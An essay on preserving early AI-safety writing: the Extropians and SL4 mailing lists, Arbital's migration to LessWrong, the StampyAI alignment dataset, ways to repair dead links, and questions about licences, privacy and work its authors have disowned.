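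With these tools, a reader can follow Yudkowsky's views on his page, from the 1998 singularity debate to his argument a year later that some goals are simply "true". To do the same in Dai's plain index of the list, the reader would have to open messages one by one. A reader can also browse a group of messages about dangerous AI without knowing what writers called it in 1996.

Readers can't yet search the site by meaning. The site would have to turn each reader's question into numbers too, and compare them with the numbers for every message. At 1,536 numbers per message, a common size, the 256,000 messages would need about 1.6 gigabytes. The maker left out this kind of search because the site runs on a small server. Readers have to use the ready-made groups or keyword-based labels, which miss a message if its author used a different word.

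The site's maker has not promised regular updates, although the list is still active. The site covers only the Extropians list and its successor. In June 2002, Dai posted "self-sampling assumption is incorrect" to both the Extropians list and everything-list, but the site does not include the replies from everything-list.

### What language models can find

Kirchner and colleagues collected a dataset of about 53.5 million words, including papers on other subjects for comparison. It has 227 pages from LessWrong's wiki and 223 from Arbital, but no mailing lists, so any message from SL4 or the Extropians list is missing unless someone copied it into a later text.

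For most of their analysis, the researchers used only Alignment Forum posts and research preprints. They sorted these into five subjects and listed the five most prolific authors in each. Yudkowsky is not on any of the lists, though he wrote a lot on Arbital. The researchers thought leaving out other sources was unlikely to bias the results strongly, because a substantial share of blog posts and reports also appeared or were announced on the Alignment Forum. Arbital's articles were not yet there in 2022. The posts from MIRI's old forum had moved there four years earlier, so the study presumably counted them.

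A gap in the researchers' collection at first made it look as if alignment preprints had dropped sharply after 2019. To fill the gap, they trained a program to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers they cited, using embeddings of titles and abstracts. Given one paper of each kind, the program rated the alignment paper higher about three times in four. The researchers used it to search recent preprints and added 4,621 to the collection, and the drop disappeared. This is good evidence that software can recognize relevant papers by their meaning. An e-mail with no abstract and a misleading subject line would be harder to recognize.

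Kirchner and colleagues announced the dataset in *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI* (2022), where they hoped it would lead to a service for searching the literature by meaning. Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, now maintain a later version. According to its description, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, it has 14,271 entries, each with a title, authors, a date, a link and the full text. The description does not list Arbital as a source, but StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* includes a 3.72-megabyte file named after Arbital.

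The instructions for the code behind StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* explain how to add embeddings of the texts, which are lists of numbers representing their meaning, to a search index that a chatbot apparently uses. Such chatbots turn a question into an embedding, retrieve the passages with the most similar embeddings, and give them to a language model to write the answer. A question about misgeneralization could then bring up "Context disaster", even though the article never uses that word.

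Some old texts may still be missing from the index or have bad links. StampyAI's code includes a script that removes forum posts without the required labels, so it could remove an old post that nobody labelled. Kirchner and colleagues list arbital.com as the source of their Arbital pages. If StampyAI's records have the same addresses, its chatbot may find the right article but give the reader a dead link. Extraction can also damage text. One plain-text extract of the Alignment Forum's "Context disaster" has lost all its formulas, leaving the sentence "Let denote our true values".

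Nobody seems to have tested how often language models find articles from Arbital or messages from SL4, or how often they name the right author. The nearest evidence comes from a 2026 project, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Its first search found only a couple of forum posts, which its author considered clearly too few. The project then collected papers by following references. It had no good systematic way to find posts, and the plan was to use StampyAI's code, which "needs work". Following references would probably miss even more of the older material, because papers seldom cite wiki pages or e-mails.

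### From a dead link to a surviving copy

Suppose that a blog post from 2016 links to a page on arbital.com, and the rest of the address is `/p/context_disaster`. The link no longer opens, but a reader can still find the article:

1. The words after `/p/` are the page's name. The reader should therefore look for "context disaster", whatever people call the idea now.
2. Replacing arbital.com with arbital.greaterwrong.com, and leaving the rest as it is, opens GreaterWrong's copy. This also works for links with `?l=` and a short code after the name, like one to the page on Arbital's features by Andreev.
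3. If GreaterWrong is down, the reader can put the whole dead address in quotation marks and search for it. The obormot.net mirror prints each page's original address at the top. For the features page, it also gives the author, Andreev, the date of creation (8 October 2015) and the date of the last update (19 August 2016).
4. To see what the blogger saw, the reader can open the article on LessWrong, with `/w/` in place of `/p/`, and look in its history for the last version from before the blog post. If the history does not go back that far, GreaterWrong's older copy is probably closer to the original than LessWrong's current text.

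A dead sl4.org link is harder to repair because it ends in a number rather than the message's subject. For later messages, changing the domain to that of Dai's copy may be enough, as the copy seems to consist of the original server's own pages. If that fails, the reader needs to find the author, subject and approximate date in the text around the link.

Suppose a LessWrong comment from 2009 mentions something Dai wrote on SL4 about AIs proving what their source code is. The timeline of Dai's writing lists a thread called "prove your source code", dated 14 July 2008. The reader can then open Dai's copy of the archive and look for that title among the messages from that day.

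## Who decides what is kept, and should everything be?

So far, whoever had the data has usually decided what to keep. Max More kept the early Extropians messages, the LessWrong team sorted the old wiki, and Borhanian copied Arbital as a volunteer. Storage is now so cheap that cost is a poor reason to throw away public writing. The harder decisions are what to show readers, who may change it, and what to do with writing that its authors have disowned or never meant to publish.

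### Complete copies and selections

In 1999, Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky, a fellow member of the Extropians list, that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky argued for keeping everything. He granted that disk space had been expensive and that there was a "privacy issue", but he thought five years of messages from such intelligent people belonged to humanity's heritage and that future schoolbooks would draw on them.

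People who want complete copies usually argue that nobody can tell in advance what will matter. More, who co-founded the institute behind the list, gives an example in a newsletter from Roots of Progress, an organization that writes about technological progress. He recalls that the novelist Charles Stross credited the ideas in *Accelerando* to years of reading the list. More has an interest in the list's reputation, but an archivist selecting messages in the 1990s could hardly have known which ones would be useful to a novelist.

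Gwern wanted a "best of SL4" because that list was so repetitive, and the Extropians archive has a similar problem. The subject lines of the 1,633 messages in one *Extropians* folder include "18 wheeler" and two about the Darwin Awards, joke prizes for people who die stupidly. A volunteer historian of transhumanism had no time to read the whole list and asked others to point out the notable people and conversations. At one minute per message, reading the 256,000 messages from the list and its successor would take about 4,300 hours, or two years of full-time work.

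Hanson's university website has a selection of 15 messages from the 1998 singularity debate that he led (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). A reader can finish it in an evening. Hanson wrote four of the messages, more than anyone else. That may be fair, since he ran the debate, but readers can't tell from the selection alone whether he left out a good objection. They can check the list's archive, which Hanson refers them to for the full discussion.

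The LessWrong team took a middle position when it imported the old wiki. It set out to preserve "any substantive content", even if some pages fitted the new site badly, but left out pages it thought random or poor. Ruby chose which pages to keep, and a reader could catch the accidental omission of "Adversarial process" only because the old wiki was still online. LessWrong notes that some of the imported pages have since been deleted or merged.

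It is probably best to keep a complete, plain copy and add a separate selection of the best parts. All of SL4 fits in 128 mebibytes, so storing the copy costs almost nothing, and people can put their effort into choosing and explaining the selection. If they choose badly, somebody else can choose again from the full copy. Software also weakens the argument that keeping everything wastes readers' time. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* groups messages by subject, so readers can skip the Darwin Awards without anybody deleting them.

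Authors sometimes choose which of their own messages to keep. The blog page *Post Health* includes a message that the blogger sent to the Extropians list in April 2000 about a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The message appears under its original date, with a note that the blogger added it to the page six years later. Gwern urged Dai to do something similar in 2011, and thought that even pasting all of Dai's e-mails on one topic into a page would be useful. Authors know which messages they still stand by, but they have little reason to republish the embarrassing ones.

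### Permission to copy

Arbital's text was under a Creative Commons licence, so volunteers did not need to ask each author for permission. The change log for Andreev's introductory page shows that Bruylant attached a page about the licence on 20 July 2016. Arbital's index also lists an "archive of all public content on Arbital", which Bruylant had attached a month earlier. But the licence did not oblige anyone to supply the data. Patrick Stevens recalled in a comment on *Arbital Scrape* that he had asked for it without success.

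Borhanian published the copied articles before knowing Arbital's licence. When Borhanian, posting as emmab, explained why the copying program was not on GitHub, readers downvoted the comment, and Borhanian offered to reconsider. Someone then asked for a licence for the program itself, and Borhanian chose two standard ones that let anyone reuse it. Borhanian finally put the program on GitHub "now that I know arbital's license", but did not explain why Arbital's licence mattered for the program. Perhaps Borhanian planned to upload it with the downloaded records, which contain Arbital's text.

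LessWrong had different terms. Users kept the copyright in their posts and gave MIRI a permanent licence to use them for the site's normal purposes, including archiving the site or transferring it to someone else. These terms cover a migration by the site's operators but don't give a volunteer the right to publish a mirror. A member of the LessWrong team was happy for people to make private copies. One user objected that authors also had to waive their moral rights, which include the right to be named as the author. That right matters in a migration because bylines can get lost.

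Since 1 December 2022, everything people post on the Effective Altruism Forum has had a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it if they credit the author. The organizers wanted to protect people who translate posts or read them aloud in podcasts. The post *From today, all new Forum content (including comments and shortform posts) will* (2022) warned users about the change, because its author feared that people would license their comments by accident. Temple, a philosophy writer, left the forum over the rule. Temple had also asked whether quoting one's own article in a post would put the article under the licence, and resented being told to consult a lawyer. The rule covers only new posts, which leaves authors' earlier choices in place but doesn't help anyone who wants to rescue older posts.

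Messages on the old mailing lists generally have no such licence, so their authors still hold the copyright. Dai's copies seem to depend on nobody objecting.

Yudkowsky's approval of the Arbital redirects was separate from copyright. The LessWrong team had already published its copies when it announced that it was waiting for him. It did not say why it needed his approval, but he had designed Arbital and written much of it, and a redirect would take visitors away from the original. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* does not mention asking for approval from Stevens, Soares or the other contributors, whose old links depended on the same decision.

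### When the author has left

Anyone with a LessWrong account can edit the imported Arbital pages, and the team especially welcomes work on unfinished ones. The team applies a "substantially higher bar" to edits of good pages written in the voice of a single author. This protects authors like Yudkowsky, since a stranger's edit to an essay under his name could make him appear to hold an opinion he doesn't. But mistakes may remain if he never returns to fix them.

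People who want larger changes can write a new lens instead. One commenter on the announcement wanted less protection for authors and proposed turning the Sequences into wiki pages, arguing that they were too important to LessWrong to let their author veto improvements.

Some imported pages are out of date. In the Alignment Forum's copy of the introductory page, Andreev still tells visitors that Arbital is in beta and that the team will keep working hard to improve it. The heading gives July 2016 as the date of the last update, though Borhanian's record includes an edit from August. On the companion page, alexei and Yudkowsky still call Arbital "an ambitious startup project". Rewriting these pages in the past tense would spoil them as records of what the founders hoped for. A dated note at the top would be enough to tell readers that the company has closed.

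A page without a personal voice is easier to correct. LessWrong's article on Eliezer Yudkowsky gives 2001 as the year he co-founded MIRI, though other records give July 2000. It also describes him as mainly concerned with the obstacles to developing a friendly AI, although he has since spent years arguing that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence. An editor can update such an article, and its history will show the earlier version.

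Arbital's editors could tag a page "Out of date", which kept it readable but stopped the site from featuring it. They could use another tag, "Opinion page", to warn readers that a page represented one position, often a single author's. Users could also sign up to maintain a page, and the introductory page had three maintainers. The LessWrong team did not list maintainers among the features it imported.

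### Work that its author has disowned

Yudkowsky has called everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". In another notice he told readers to assume that a different person with the same name had written anything from 2001 or earlier, and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a reader's list, puts the cutoff for his work on AI at 2006. But he thinks a book chapter he wrote in 2002 is still a decent hypothesis about how the human mind evolved, even though it is no longer useful for building an AI.

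In the discussion of the timeline, readers were trying to work out whether he had written a certain text in 1993. One of them apparently took his joke about being a different person as a denial, until another suggested he only meant that he had changed a lot. By then somebody had retracted the claim that the text was his, and the site had no way to undo a retraction.

There is a good argument for taking such work down. Yudkowsky's early plan, as a reader summarizes it, was to build a superintelligence regardless of ethical problems. The reasoning was that the machine would discover real moral values if they existed, and that nothing would be lost if they didn't. He later realized that somebody could reverse the goals of any such machine without making it less intelligent, so intelligence alone would not make it good. A newcomer who read only the early pages could mistake a plan Yudkowsky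 now considers dangerous for his current advice.

The institute's own website could mislead people about what was current. A reader started the LessWrong thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* after finding a link to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in the institute's FAQ. The document was about ten years old and full of dead links, and the reader wondered whether it was worth reading. Someone replied that it was simplest to call it obsolete.

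But in a comment on *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, another reader wrote that this document had led them to Yudkowsky's writing, and so to LessWrong, only a year or two earlier. They still found its section on not expecting an AI to behave like a person especially insightful. Someone else, whom the document had inspired to work on friendly AI, complained that Yudkowsky had deleted or withheld much of his other early work, and called this "brand control".

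Disowned work is also evidence about its author. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* considers, among other things, whether Yudkowsky had good reason in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident that AI would improve suddenly. He has written about his old mistakes himself, in essays collected in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) with titles such as "My Best and Worst Mistake" and "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". LessWrong's old wiki page of the same name dates the events to roughly 2000 to 2003. People who tell their own story choose which errors to include, so readers need the original messages to judge whether he has been fair to his younger self and to those who argued with him.

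A warning is therefore better than removal in most cases, and it is most likely to survive copying if it is part of the text. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the information was current as of May 2004 and should last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added that the insight had taken only two days to arrive, but that the text was still not far off. The essay on deference has a similar addition listing what its author would now change or leave out.

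### Names, likes and private lists

Someone who wrote to the Extropians list in 1997 could have known that a public archive existed, but could not have expected a website that gathers all their messages on one page and, for some authors, links to a Wikipedia article about them. Yudkowsky has said that in 2000 he lived by the rule that people should always be ready to have their thoughts broadcast to the world without embarrassment. A commenter replied that this would have been a foolish rule for someone who discovered scientific materialism in the year 1200. The rule also did not bind the people who wrote to him.

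The usual reply is that the messages were public from the start and belong to conversations with other people. Deleting one person's messages makes the rest hard to follow, and Roko's deletions may have broken links in other people's essays. Deleting a message may not even remove its words. Newstrom's message about the early archive survives as a quotation in Yudkowsky's answer. In the 2011 discussion of SL4, Gwern complained about a list member by name. Another commenter removed the name when quoting the complaint, but Gwern's original comment still includes it.

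A site's owner can still help someone who requests removal by taking their name out of author pages and search results but leaving the conversation in place. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, instead keeps the old versions of deleted pages on its wiki. A deleted page's address shows a notice that the page no longer exists, and readers can look up when and why it was deleted, and read or restore the old versions. That works well for an outdated article, but readers would still be able to reach private information with one click.

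Likes are a smaller problem, since users knew that others could see them and few people would mind others knowing they liked a page about logarithms. A vote on whether "our community" should leave the United States reveals more about the voter. Each record in Borhanian's copy has a field called `votesAnonymous`, so Arbital's software apparently allowed anonymous votes on some pages. An archivist could likewise publish the totals and withhold the names, but historians then could not see which researchers doubted a claim.

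Private lists are the hardest case because their members were promised privacy. Max More may have kept nearly all the messages from the Extropians list's members-only years, when nobody was allowed to pass them on, but he can give permission only for his own. Anyone who kept e-mails from decision-theory-workshop, the closed list on how agents should choose, is in the same position. But if nobody publishes these messages, outsiders will have to rely on members' memories of who thought of what, and permission gets harder to obtain as people die or lose touch.

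Members can publish their own messages, as cousin_it did. Someone could also write summaries without names, as Yudkowsky considered doing for his closed list. Or a member could give a library all the messages on condition that it keeps them closed for, say, 30 years. With that delay, the Extropians messages from 1991 to mid-1996 would all be open by now. Nobody seems to have made such an arrangement for any of these lists, so their survival depends on a few people's old disks.
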